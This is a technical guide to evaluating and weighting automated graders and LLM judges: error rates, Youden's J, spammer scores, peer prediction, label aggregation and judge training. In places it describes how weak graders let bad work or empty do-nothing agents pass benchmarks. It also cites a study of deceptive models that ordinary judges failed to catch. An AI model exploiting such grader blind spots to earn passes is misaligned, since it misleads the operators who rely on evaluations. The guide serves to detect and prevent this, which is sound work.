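4. Remove them before anyone acts on the verdicts. Otherwise, someone might merge the bad code that passed, or a training run might reward it.
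5. Compare the verdicts with the list, separately for each kind of piece.

If a blank answer passes, the operator can first check the grader's raw reply. If the reply is "fail" but the recorded result is a pass, the code that records the result is broken. If blank answers fail but near-misses pass, the operator can compare the scores of the good and bad versions. A higher cut-off will help if the bad versions consistently score lower, but if the scores are the same, the judge isn't detecting the difference. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends testing judges on controlled alterations of this kind, because a judge may agree with experts on routine passes and still miss most subtle defects.

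A second model's approval is a weaker check. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes a study of AI code review in which a second model re-examined 40 verdicts and agreed with all of them. The paper warns against treating this as verification. The two models may make the same mistakes, and even after 40 agreements, their true disagreement rate could be about 7%.

### Monitoring a grader over time

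Exam boards continuously check examiners with seeded work. When examiners mark on screen, a board can mix in scripts that senior examiners have already marked, and suspend any examiner whose marks stray too far from the agreed ones. The same method works for automated graders.

Suppose a grader normally catches 80% of bad work, and the operator slips in five bad pieces a day and investigates whenever the grader catches fewer than two. If the grader hasn't changed, this rule will produce a false alarm about once every five months. If the grader starts catching only 5% of bad work, there is a 98% chance of an alarm on the first day. Smaller declines take longer to detect. The operator would need about 110 bad pieces, or three weeks at this rate, to have a good chance of noticing a fall from 80% to 70%.

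The seeded pieces also need to be replaced regularly. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, points out that re-scoring a fixed set can show whether a judge has changed, but not whether a new version of the graded system makes mistakes the judge misses. Recent failures of the current system are therefore the best source of new pieces.

An operator who has measured how well graders distinguish good work from bad can penalise those that do it poorly. Using the pass rate alone would also penalise graders that pass nearly everything because the work they grade is good.

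### Fourteen judges of feedback on student programs

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured what judges miss when most of the work they judge is good. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. The same 14 models then judged all the feedback, marking each comment valid or invalid. A comment was invalid if it made a wrong suggestion or referred to code that wasn't in the student's program.

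Human experts had labelled the nearly 6,000 comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% invalid. Most of the judges passed more than 96% of the valid comments but caught less than 25% of the invalid ones. A judge with exactly those rates would have a J of 0.21. It would be about 91% accurate on this mix of comments, slightly worse than a judge that passed everything.

The pass rate would not have exposed the problem. The same judge would pass about 94% of the comments, and with a base rate of 92.5%, the limit derived above allows a specificity of up to 74%. Human labels were needed to show that the actual specificity was below 25%.

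Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but it also passed the smallest share of valid ones, 83.8%. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges. If each judge had independently caught a quarter of the invalid comments, fewer than 2% would have got past them all. The judges clearly missed many of the same comments, and no voting rule can catch an invalid comment that every judge passed.

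These are results for models mostly from 2024 and early 2025, on a single task, so the percentages may not apply to current judges.

### The minority veto

Jain and colleagues mainly wanted to estimate what share of each system's comments was valid. They tried several ways of combining the verdicts and compared the results with the experts' figures.

| Method | Largest error, in percentage points |
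|---|---|
| One judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, after repairing the data | 4.8 |
| Veto by any four judges, after repairing the data | 2.8 |
| Regression, using five labelled systems | 1.2 |

The largest error by a single judge was on the strict side. The judge estimated that 75.2% of Qwen Coder Plus's comments were valid, while the experts put the figure at 92.8%. A judge that tends to pass bad work can still give an estimate that is too low.

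Broken output from the judges caused much of the majority vote's error. The analysis could not match 9.7% of the verdicts to a comment, usually because a judge had changed the wording, the line number or the label. The majority rule passed a comment only if at least eight judges had approved it, so a missing verdict counted against the comment. Repairing the mismatches cut the share of unmatched verdicts to 3.5% and the largest error from 14.8 points to 4.8.

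The minority veto rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. A missing verdict doesn't count as a veto, so broken output affects this rule much less. The rule raised specificity from 19.2% under the majority vote to 30.9% and kept sensitivity at 95.5%.

But the veto still passed 69% of the invalid comments. Its estimates were close partly because its false passes and false fails roughly cancelled out. With these error rates, they cancel exactly when 94% of the comments are valid, and for five of the six systems, between 92.8% and 95.4% were valid. If only half of a system's comments were valid, the same error rates would give it a pass rate of about 82%. The best number of vetoes will also vary between tasks, and Jain and colleagues needed human labels to choose four.

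### The regression correction

The regression applies the earlier pass-rate equation to each pair of system and judge. The 14 systems and 14 judges give 196 observed pass rates and 42 unknowns: a base rate for each system and two error rates for each judge. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce the observed pass rates.

Even with this much data, the largest error without any labels was 15.8 points, because the same pass rates can have more than one explanation. If the systems differ twice as much in quality and every judge has half the J, the gaps between the systems' pass rates stay the same. Setting the scale requires labels for at least some systems.

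Jain and colleagues therefore added a penalty for departing from the values measured on labelled systems, weighting specificity ten times as heavily as sensitivity. With one labelled system, their approach matched the best voting method. With five, its largest error fell to an average of 1.2 points.

That result is less impressive than it may seem. The six systems' base rates all lay between 86.5% and 95.4%, and each test used labels from five systems to predict the sixth. Guessing that the sixth matched the mean of the other five would have missed by 2.3 points on average, and the regression's error was about half that.

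The method also assumes that a judge has the same error rates on every system. It corrects only a system's overall score, so an operator who must keep individual bad comments from reaching students still needs a better grader.

### Specificity in newer models

Some 2026 judges also pass a lot of bad work. Li had three models judge patches by 35 coding agents on 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Each judge was given the issue and the patch but could not run tests. The benchmark's tests determined the correct verdicts. The table gives the median across the agents.

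| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.87 | 0.34 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.78 | 0.60 |

GPT-6 Sol caught far more bad patches than the other two, but it also rejected more good ones. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the benchmark's tests, which have known flaws.

Pass rates for failed patches varied widely between agents, which the medians don't show. GPT-6 Sol passed 2% of one agent's failed patches and 69% of another's. Li found that, on the same issues, the judges passed failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21–26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. The same pattern appeared in eight configurations of a different coding agent. Stronger agents may make mistakes that are harder to spot. Whatever the cause, an operator who tests a judge on an old system's failures may overestimate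 how many of a new system's failures it will catch.

Specificity also depends heavily on the task and on what the judge can see. Gandalf, which could open the files it was judging, reached a specificity of 0.86 on BankerVerifierBench. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 passed 112 invalid mathematical proofs and rejected 95 valid ones, while the smaller Intern-S2-Preview-35B passed 251 invalid proofs and rejected 17 valid ones.

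Other recent judges are too strict. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) compared several model judges with legal experts, who passed 67.7% of the items. GPT-5.4 passed 66.3%, while the Claude and Gemini judges wrongly failed more than three items for every one they wrongly passed. An operator therefore can't assume that an untested language-model judge will be lenient.

### Graders that pass an agent for doing nothing

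A grader can be faulty even if it doesn't use a language model. In τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, some airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, and the agent is supposed to recognise this and refuse. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returned only empty responses also passed these tasks. It passed 38% of the airline tasks overall, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%.

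These figures are for the 2025 version of the benchmark. They show why it is worth running a do-nothing agent before looking at anyone's score. Without that comparison, a pass rate of 38% would look unremarkable. Any serious agent has to beat the do-nothing agent's pass rate, and the tasks that the do-nothing agent passes are the ones whose grading needs repair.

Zhu and colleagues checked ten popular agent benchmarks and found grading flaws in seven. On SWE-Lancer, which tests freelance programming work, an agent could score 100% without solving a single task. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its random tests left too much out. Some test inputs can't reveal an error. For example, the function ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a test that uses only negative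 numbers will pass a program that always returns zero.

A larger audit suggests that faulty tasks are common. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it reported major problems in 25.7% of the tasks. Besides grading faults, the problems included unclear instructions and software environments that lacked something the task required. Safety and alignment benchmarks had the highest rate of major problems, at 42.2%, and about half of all the problems in them concerned grading.

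The auditor also makes mistakes. On one benchmark, Wang and colleagues compared its findings with 21 problems that the maintainers had fixed independently, and it had found 14 of them. Only 58% of its findings clearly matched one of those fixes, although some of the rest were real problems that the maintainers had not addressed. The 25.7% is therefore a rough estimate, and an operator should confirm each reported problem before removing a task.

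### Graders that fail everything

A grader that fails everything has a specificity of 1 and a J of 0. It can look impressively rigorous, especially in a test that contains only bad work. The limit for this case is:

sensitivity ≤ pass rate / base rate

If 70% of the work is good and a grader passes only 2% of all work, it passes at most about 3% of the good work. A grader that fails nearly everything can be tested the same way, using known good pieces. If it fails all 30 of them, its sensitivity (the share of good work it passes) is below about 9.5%, with 95% confidence.

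Current models often make errors of this kind when they write grading programs. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested programs that 19 models had written to check the work of AI agents. Depending on the model, the programs accepted only 21–70% of valid solutions and rejected 79–96% of invalid ones. On tasks that required an agent to leave a system in a particular state, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs accepted none of the attempts to cheat, but they also accepted only 23% of valid solutions. If the benchmark had not included valid solutions, these programs would have looked excellent.

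*GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) reports a fault that gave a completely broken test a perfect score. GateTruth uses mutation testing to measure how well the tests for computer-chip designs catch planted errors. If the folder of hidden tests was missing, every faulty copy of a design failed with the same setup error, and GateTruth counted each failure as a caught error. In one case it reported a detection rate of 100%, or 11 out of 11, when the tests had not run at all.

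GateTruth now fixes this by running the correct design first and stopping if it fails, because a test that rejects a correct design can't provide evidence that it has detected an error. Any operator who tests a grader on known bad work should also test it on known good work, since otherwise a crash can look like a correct rejection.

Bhadra found two other faults that had inflated the results. At first, all 60 sets of tests for GateTruth's own design tasks appeared to catch at least 95% of planted errors. But the program had left out 72 altered copies that Bhadra believed were equivalent to the original designs. When Bhadra ran the tests on them, 36 were caught, so at least half were not equivalent. The program had also counted copies that did not compile as caught errors. After both corrections, only 46 of the 60 sets caught at least 95%.

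Bhadra then applied the corrected method to RTLLM v2.0, a public benchmark of 50 chip designs. Bhadra could not audit four of them, including one whose official solution failed its own tests. Of the other 46 sets of tests, 72% caught fewer than 95% of the planted errors. Three caught none, and two of those passed designs whose main output was the exact opposite of what it should have been.

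## Weighting and paying graders by how well they discriminate

When a grader barely separates good work from bad, the operator can give its verdicts less weight, stop using it, or, if the grader is a person, reduce their pay. For a language model, the equivalent of pay is a score that sets its weight or serves as a reward in training. The penalty should depend on how poorly the grader discriminates. Penalising a high pass rate is simpler but usually makes the grading worse.

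### Why pass quotas fail

Suppose an operator tries to prevent lenient grading by letting graders pass at most 70% of answers. On the batch of 900 good and 100 bad answers, even a perfect grader has to fail 200 good ones. A grader that used to pass everything can comply by failing 30% of answers at random. It now fails 270 good answers and 30 bad ones, so its accuracy drops from 90% to 66% while its J stays at 0. The problem is also harder to notice because the grader's pass rate no longer looks suspicious.

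A grader that flips a coin also has a J of 0, though its 50% pass rate may look ideal to someone who expects a good grader to be tough. Setting the target pass rate at the true base rate doesn't help, because a grader can match a base rate of 90% by passing a random 90% of answers. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, considered rewarding graders whose average verdict matched the base rate, but found it hard to design a scheme of this kind that made honest effort the most profitable strategy.

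### The spammer score

With a labelled set, the operator can penalise poor discrimination directly. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, studied people who label data online for small payments. They defined a spammer as someone whose labels do not depend on the right answer, such as a worker who clicks without looking. Their score is the square of Youden's J:

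spammer score = (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Despite the name, a high score is good and a spammer gets 0. The table shows the scores of six graders when 90% of the answers are good.

| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Pass rate | J | Spammer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Fails 30% at random | 0.70 | 0.30 | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
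| Competent judge | 0.90 | 0.80 | 83% | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Competent judge, verdicts swapped | 0.10 | 0.20 | 17% | −0.70 | 0.49 |
| Perfect | 1 | 1 | 90% | 1 | 1 |

The score is 0 for all three graders that ignore quality, whatever their pass rates. Raykar and Yu squared J because a grader that reliably gives the wrong verdict is useful once someone notices and reverses its verdicts. J itself is safer for deciding pay, since a grader with swapped verdicts shouldn't be rewarded until someone fixes it.

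On only 30 good and 30 bad answers, a grader that flips a coin has about an 8% chance of scoring a J of 0.2 or more by luck. If the operator pays for positive scores and ignores negative ones, coin-flippers will make money on average, so negative scores should count against later positive ones. A grader paid by J has a reason to choose the threshold that maximises J. If a false pass is much more harmful than J assumes, the operator should base pay on the total harm from errors instead.

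### Weighting the verdicts of several graders

When several graders mark the same answer, the operator can use their error rates to combine the verdicts. Before anyone grades the answer, the odds that it is good are the base rate divided by one minus the base rate. Each verdict then multiplies the odds by how much more likely that verdict is for a good answer than for a bad one. For a pass, this ratio is sensitivity / (1 − specificity), and for a fail it is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each verdict gets a weight:

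weight of a pass = ln[sensitivity / (1 − specificity)]

weight of a fail = ln[(1 − sensitivity) / specificity]

Adding these weights to ln[base rate / (1 − base rate)] gives the log-odds that the answer is good. A total above zero means the answer is more likely good than bad. The sum is valid only if the graders make their errors independently, meaning that one grader's verdict doesn't help predict another's among good answers alone or among bad answers alone.

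If J is 0, sensitivity equals 1 − specificity and any verdict the grader gives has a weight of 0. In this example, one of three graders passes everything:

| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Weight of a pass | Weight of a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, competent | 0.90 | 0.80 | +1.50 | −2.08 |
| B, weak | 0.70 | 0.60 | +0.56 | −0.69 |
| C, passes everything | 1 | 0 | 0 | never fails |

Suppose half of the answers are good, and A fails an answer that B and C pass. A majority vote would pass it, but the weights add up to −2.08 + 0.56 + 0 = −1.52, which gives only an 18% chance that the answer is good. If 90% of the answers were good, the same verdicts would give a 66% chance, so the base rate can change the decision.

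C also distorts the majority vote on other answers. Because C always votes to pass, an answer fails only if both A and B fail it. The panel's specificity is 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48 and its J is 0.45, compared with 0.70 for A alone. If half of the answers are good, the weighted vote always follows A, and B's verdict only changes how confident we should be.

Weighting also keeps useful information from graders with a low J. A judge that passes 96% of good work and catches 25% of bad work, roughly like many in the study by Jain and colleagues, gets a weight of only 0.25 for a pass and −1.83 for a fail. One fail therefore outweighs seven passes, which helps explain why a minority veto worked better than a majority vote in that study.

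### Does weighting help with language-model judges?

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) tested weighted votes on benchmarks where a judge picks the better of two answers. On JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs with objectively correct answers, a majority vote of 38 judges was right 70.4% of the time and a log-odds vote 73.9%. But a similarly weighted vote of only the three judges that did best on the labelled half of the data was right 80.3% of the time. On RewardBench, with 104 judges, the three figures were 90.2%, 93.6% and 95.7%.

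Adding weak judges made the weighted vote less accurate, which could not happen if the judges' errors were independent and their error rates known. The most likely reason is that many of the judges make the same mistakes, so the formula counts the same evidence several times.

Li nevertheless recommends keeping the weak judges, because the full panel gave better probabilities after a further adjustment on labelled data. On JudgeBench, the full panel's log loss, a penalty for putting too little probability on the right answer, was 0.016, against 0.019 for the best five judges. These losses are surprisingly low, because if 26% of the panel's verdicts were still wrong, the loss would be at least 0.18. The adjustment must have removed nearly all the errors. Rescaling a single score can do that only if the score already separated the two classes almost perfectly or nearly all the pairs had the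 same label. Neither seems a safe basis for a general rule, so an operator who wants a plain verdict should try a few of the best judges first.

### Estimating error rates without labels

The weights above require error rates, which normally come from a labelled set. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate them from the graders' verdicts alone. Their example was medical records, where observers' entries may differ and nobody knows the patient's true answer. For pass/fail grading, the method works like this:

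1. For each answer, take the share of graders that passed it as a first guess at the probability that it is good.
2. Treat those probabilities as if they were labels. Their average gives the base rate. An answer with a probability of 0.75 counts as three quarters of a good answer and one quarter of a bad one when calculating each grader's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use these rates and the log-odds formula to recalculate the probability that each answer is good.
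4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

A grader that often disagrees with the others gets lower estimated rates, so its verdicts count for less in the next round. Whatever the initial guesses are, a grader that passes everything gets a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0 in the first round and has no influence after that.

The method needs at least three graders that discriminate. Two graders can produce four combinations of verdicts, whose frequencies give three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns: the base rate and two error rates for each grader. With three graders, there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns. We must also assume that graders are generally better than chance. Otherwise, calling every good answer bad and every bad answer good would fit the verdicts equally well. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated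 Classifications* (2025) relies on the same assumption for a related model, which estimates one judge's error rates from its repeated verdicts. It also finds that how well the model recovers the truth depends on the size of J.

Raykar and Yu adapted Dawid and Skene's method to find spammers. Their version pulls every grader's estimated J towards 0 unless there is strong evidence against it, and drops the graders that stay there. In a simulation with five good graders and up to 100 spammers, it identified almost 90% of the spammers, while the original method with a simple cut-off identified about 40%. But when good or bad items were very rare, a plain majority vote seemed to do better than either version, because there were too few of them to estimate one of the error rates. This could be a serious problem for an operator whose system produces 98% good work.

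With real language-model judges, the gains are small. In the JudgeBench test, Dawid and Skene's method was right 70.9% of the time, half a point better than a majority vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that the method raised a panel's accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5% on one dataset and lowered it from 72.0% to 70.7% on another. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses the method more modestly, to rank individual verdicts by how uncertain they are. An operator could use this ranking to decide which answers a person should read first.

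### How shared errors mislead the method

Dawid and Skene's method finds the explanation that best accounts for agreement, but judges can agree because they make the same mistakes. Suppose half of the answers are good, and a panel consists of a perfect human grader and three copies of the competent judge that always give identical verdicts. The method will treat the copies' shared verdict as the truth and every disagreement as the human's error. It will therefore estimate J at 1 for each copy and 0.71 for the human.

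Even with each judge's true error rates, the formula overcounts judges that duplicate each other. Suppose the competent judge A fails an answer, and ten identical copies of the weak judge B pass it. Starting from even odds, the formula adds B's weight ten times and puts the chance that the answer is good at 97%. The ten copies provide only one judge's worth of evidence, so the correct figure is 18%, the same as with a single copy of B.

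Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, proved the stronger result that a method that assumes independence can keep making a fixed share of errors however many judges the operator adds, even when every judge is better than chance. Their alternative also estimates how strongly each pair of judges tends to agree. It did better than the classical methods on tests of relevance, toxicity and summarisation with six judges. More judges mean more pairs to estimate, though, so the method is likely to need plenty of data.

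### Paying for agreement beyond chance

Peer prediction pays graders according to one another's verdicts when nobody knows the right ones. Paying for simple agreement would reward graders who pass everything, because they always agree with each other. Dasgupta and Ghosh solved this by looking at several tasks. They were concerned that crowd workers, and students marking each other's assignments in large online courses, might save effort by approving everything.

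Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, describe a simple version. A grader earns 1 point for agreeing with a peer on an answer that both have marked. It loses 1 point if its verdict on a second answer matches the peer's verdict on a third. Because the last two verdicts concern different answers, they can match only by chance. The graders don't know in advance which answers will count for which purpose. On average:

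pay = agreement on the same answer − agreement on different answers

The table gives the average pay for several pairs of graders when 80% of the answers are good.

| Grader and peer | Agreement, same answer | Agreement, different answers | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both perfect | 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Competent judge, perfect peer | 0.88 | 0.656 | 0.224 |
| Passes everything, perfect peer | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
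| Flips a coin, perfect peer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both pass everything | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The perfect peer passes 80% of answers, so the grader that passes everything agrees with it 80% of the time, whether they grade the same answer or different ones, and earns nothing. Two perfect graders always agree on the same answer. On different answers, both give a pass with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both give a fail with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they agree with probability 0.68.

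If the graders' errors are independent, the average pay simplifies to:

pay = 2 × base rate × (1 − base rate) × J of the grader × J of the peer

(Dasgupta and Ghosh's simplified formula omits the factor of 2, which doesn't affect their conclusions.) So with a given peer, the scheme pays in proportion to J without using labels. But a good grader whose peer passes everything earns nothing, so pay is comparable only between graders with the same peers. Pay also almost disappears when nearly all the work is good. At a base rate of 0.98, two perfect graders earn 0.04 per round. They would need about 100 rounds for their average pay to be two standard errors above zero, compared with about nine at a base rate of 0.80.

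Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that if everyone else makes an effort and reports honestly, it pays to do the same, and that no other stable pattern of behaviour pays more. Shnayder and colleagues extended the idea to scales with more than two grades. On a five-point scale, two graders who give 4 and 5 may well have seen the same quality, so counting only exact matches would be unfair. Their Correlated Agreement method treats two grades as agreeing if they occur together more often than they would by chance. Under it, honest reporting pays at least as much as any other strategy and more than grading without looking.

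These proofs are about people who respond to pay. Rewarding a judge doesn't change how it grades if its weights and prompt are fixed, so peer prediction can only estimate how well it discriminates. The incentives do matter if the operator uses the score to train the judge.

### Peer prediction with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to models' answers. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely each answer is. An answer earns a high score if seeing it helps the expert predict the other models' answers. The expert never has to decide which answer is right, so it can be much weaker than the models it assesses.

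They tested the method on questions from 85 domains with models of 135 million to 405 billion parameters. Ordinary LLM judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5–20 times their size. Peer prediction worked well across large size gaps, including some where the answering model was over 100 times the size of the expert. Training an 8-billion-parameter model with scores from a 135-million-parameter expert restored most of the truthfulness it had lost through malicious training.

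The results are promising for comparing answers when no judge is strong enough to check them. But the method only ranks answers and doesn't determine whether any is good enough to pass. The main proof also assumes that all the models start with the same background beliefs. Qiu and colleagues relax this assumption for a large, varied group of models. Even then, the method rewards models for reporting what they believe, so if they all believe the same falsehood, honest models will repeat it.

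Another version, in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025), asks a model whether two responses come from the same source. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains how to score this as the share of same-source pairs that the model recognises minus the share of unrelated pairs that it mistakes for same-source ones. The score is calculated in the same way as J, but it measures the model's skill at matching sources, which may have little to do with quality.

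### Judges that agree for the wrong reasons

The main weakness of peer prediction is that graders can agree about something other than quality. Suppose two judges ignore quality and pass the longer half of the answers. They always agree when they grade the same answer and agree half the time when they grade different ones, so each earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.50. Two perfect graders earn only 0.32 when 80% of the answers are good. Judges can do this without conspiring if they picked up the same preference in training.

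Kohli measured how much judges' errors overlap. Nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence followed from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. Kohli treated the majority human label as correct and calculated the average correlation between the errors of each pair of judges. The standard formula for effective sample size then gives the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

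effective votes = number of judges / [1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation]

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. The panel was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for its best member. In Kohli's simulation, nine independent judges with the same error rates reached about 94%. On two other similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

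Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes, so the overlap probably didn't come only from ambiguous items, on which models could reasonably differ from a narrow human majority. A test on RewardBench, where judges choose between two answers, gave a similar figure of 1.99. These tests used mostly models from 2024 and 2025 and didn't include pointwise grading of long work, so the exact number may differ for other panels.

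Using judges from different companies lowered the correlation between their errors by only 0.047, on average, compared with using judges from the same company. The highest correlation, 0.603, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

Running one model several times is worse still. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.944–0.972 between votes from the same Qwen3 model, which would make nine votes equivalent to about 1.05 independent ones. For a MiniMax model, the correlations were 0.664–0.706, which would make nine votes equivalent to about 1.4.

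Subtracting what a typical model would say doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) measured how much two models' labels still overlapped after controlling for another label from one of them. On human preference data, the remaining overlap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was 0.197, against a baseline of 0.05 for random labels. Between GPT-4 and Mistral it was only 0.055, so some pairs are much closer to independent than others.

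An operator can test for shared errors with known bad answers. Suppose two judges each pass 20 of 100 bad answers. If their errors were independent, both would pass about four of the same answers. If they share 16, the correlation between their errors is 0.75, and the second judge adds very little. The operator should repeat the test with good answers, and include short good answers and long bad ones to find out whether length explains the agreement. Kohli's estimate of effective votes became stable at around 200 items, so most teams can run this test.

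Shnayder and colleagues mention random checks against the truth as another remedy. Dasgupta and Ghosh considered this wasteful for crowd workers, because it takes a lot of checking to keep each worker honest. A fixed LLM judge doesn't change between checks, so one labelled set can cover thousands of verdicts. For most operators of LLM judges, labels are therefore a better basis for penalties than peer prediction, which is more useful for choosing which judges to check first.

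### From investigation to removal

A suspicious pass rate, a falling J or low peer-prediction pay is a reason to investigate, for example by mixing known good and bad examples into the work the judge grades. The cause may be a fault in the code that reads the judge's output, and the judge shouldn't be penalised for that. Low agreement with the panel doesn't prove the judge is at fault either, since it may be the only one that is right. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* describes methods that filter out colluding graders as outliers, but if most of a panel shares an error, these methods may filter out a careful grader.

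If the labelled set shows that a judge discriminates poorly, the operator can reduce its influence straight away with log-odds weights. Judges with overlapping errors also need lower weights as a group. A rough correction is to multiply each weight by the number of effective votes divided by the number of judges. This factor is 2.18 / 9, or 0.24, for Kohli's panel, and 0.1 for ten identical copies, which correctly reduces them to one vote. If the judge works alone, no panel can compensate for it, so a person should check its passes in the meantime.

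The next step is to try to repair the judge with a new cut-off, a reference answer, a better model or further training. Any of these changes requires a new backtest.

The operator should remove a judge if the whole plausible range for its J is still below the required minimum after a repair. Testing on 30 known bad answers can be enough to show this for a judge that passes nearly everything. The operator should also remove a judge whose output is often unreadable. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* suggests requiring readable verdicts at least 90% of the time.

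Even a fairly accurate judge can be worth removing from a majority vote if it mostly repeats the others' errors. When Kohli took judges out of the nine-model panel one at a time, accuracy rose in six of the nine cases. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Removing graders calls for more caution when experts legitimately disagree about the work. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) warns that filtering out supposed spammers can distort the spread of labels, and the people it removes may simply hold a minority view.

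Removing a judge does not undo the passes it has already given, so the operator should have a better grader recheck a sample of them, starting with those that would do the most harm if wrong.

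## Training judges and rubric writers to discriminate

An operator who can train models can reward a weak judge for telling good work from bad, instead of reweighting or removing it. The same approach can train a rubric writer, a model that writes the criteria for each new task in place of a human expert. Both kinds of training usually involve reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely.

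### Why equal rewards teach nothing

Much of this work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = reward − mean reward of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model writes four summaries of the sleep-app trial described earlier, and a judge applies two criteria worth one point each.

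| | Summary 1 | Summary 2 | Summary 3 | Summary 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names both treatments | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives the size of the main result | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Total reward | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Advantage | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

On its own, the criterion about treatments would give every summary an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0, so the model would learn nothing from it. Adding it to the other criterion raises every reward and the mean by one point, which leaves the advantages as they were. A criterion that every summary fails has no effect either. (Some versions of GRPO also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, but zero stays zero.)

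Such criteria are common. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026), between 52.3% and 80.5% of criteria got the same verdict for every answer in a group, depending on the dataset and model. These criteria may still become useful later. If the model starts leaving out one of the treatments, some summaries will fail that criterion, and training will push the model to include the treatment again.

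A judge that passes everything makes every criterion useless in this way. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives the general rule that the learning signal in group-based training is multiplied by J, provided the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. False passes raise the average reward of the whole group, and subtracting the mean removes that increase. A judge that flips a coin also has a J of 0, but its rewards differ between answers, so it pushes the model in random directions.

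### Training a judge on labelled verdicts

When the model being trained is the judge, the group is several verdicts on the same piece of work, and each verdict that matches the known label earns a reward. If the label is "fail" and two of eight verdicts are "fail", those two get an advantage of +0.75 and the other six get −0.25. If all eight verdicts pass the bad work, they all get an advantage of 0 and the judge learns nothing. The most useful examples are therefore those the judge gets right only some of the time.

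The reward also has to discourage passing everything, because a judge that always passes would score well on plain accuracy if most of the examples were good. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter reward to train small models to mark each step of a mathematical proof as correct or incorrect. The labels came from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A language model wrote each step in both English and Lean, and the first step that failed for a mathematical reason was labelled incorrect, along with every step after it. This produced 152,005 labelled steps without human labelling.

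For a proof that contains an error, the reward is:

reward = 0.7 × (share of correct steps marked correct × share of incorrect steps marked incorrect) + 0.3 if the overall verdict is right

Suppose the last two of a proof's six steps are wrong. A judge that marks every step correct earns 0. One that marks every step incorrect earns 0.30, for the overall verdict alone. One that marks only the last step incorrect earns 0.7 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. About 60% of the proofs in the collection have no error, so a judge that always passes would still average about 0.60. But on each flawed proof it would earn less than any attempt that found part of the error, and the training depends on that comparison.

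After training, a model with 4 billion parameters labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of 200 held-out proofs, up from 48.2%. Four much larger commercial models scored between 71.7% and 80.3%. On a separate set of olympiad-level proofs, the small model's balanced accuracy was 66.4% (J ≈ 0.33), compared with 80.7–85.4% (J ≈ 0.61–0.71) for the commercial models. Much of the small model's skill therefore did not carry over to the olympiad-level proofs.

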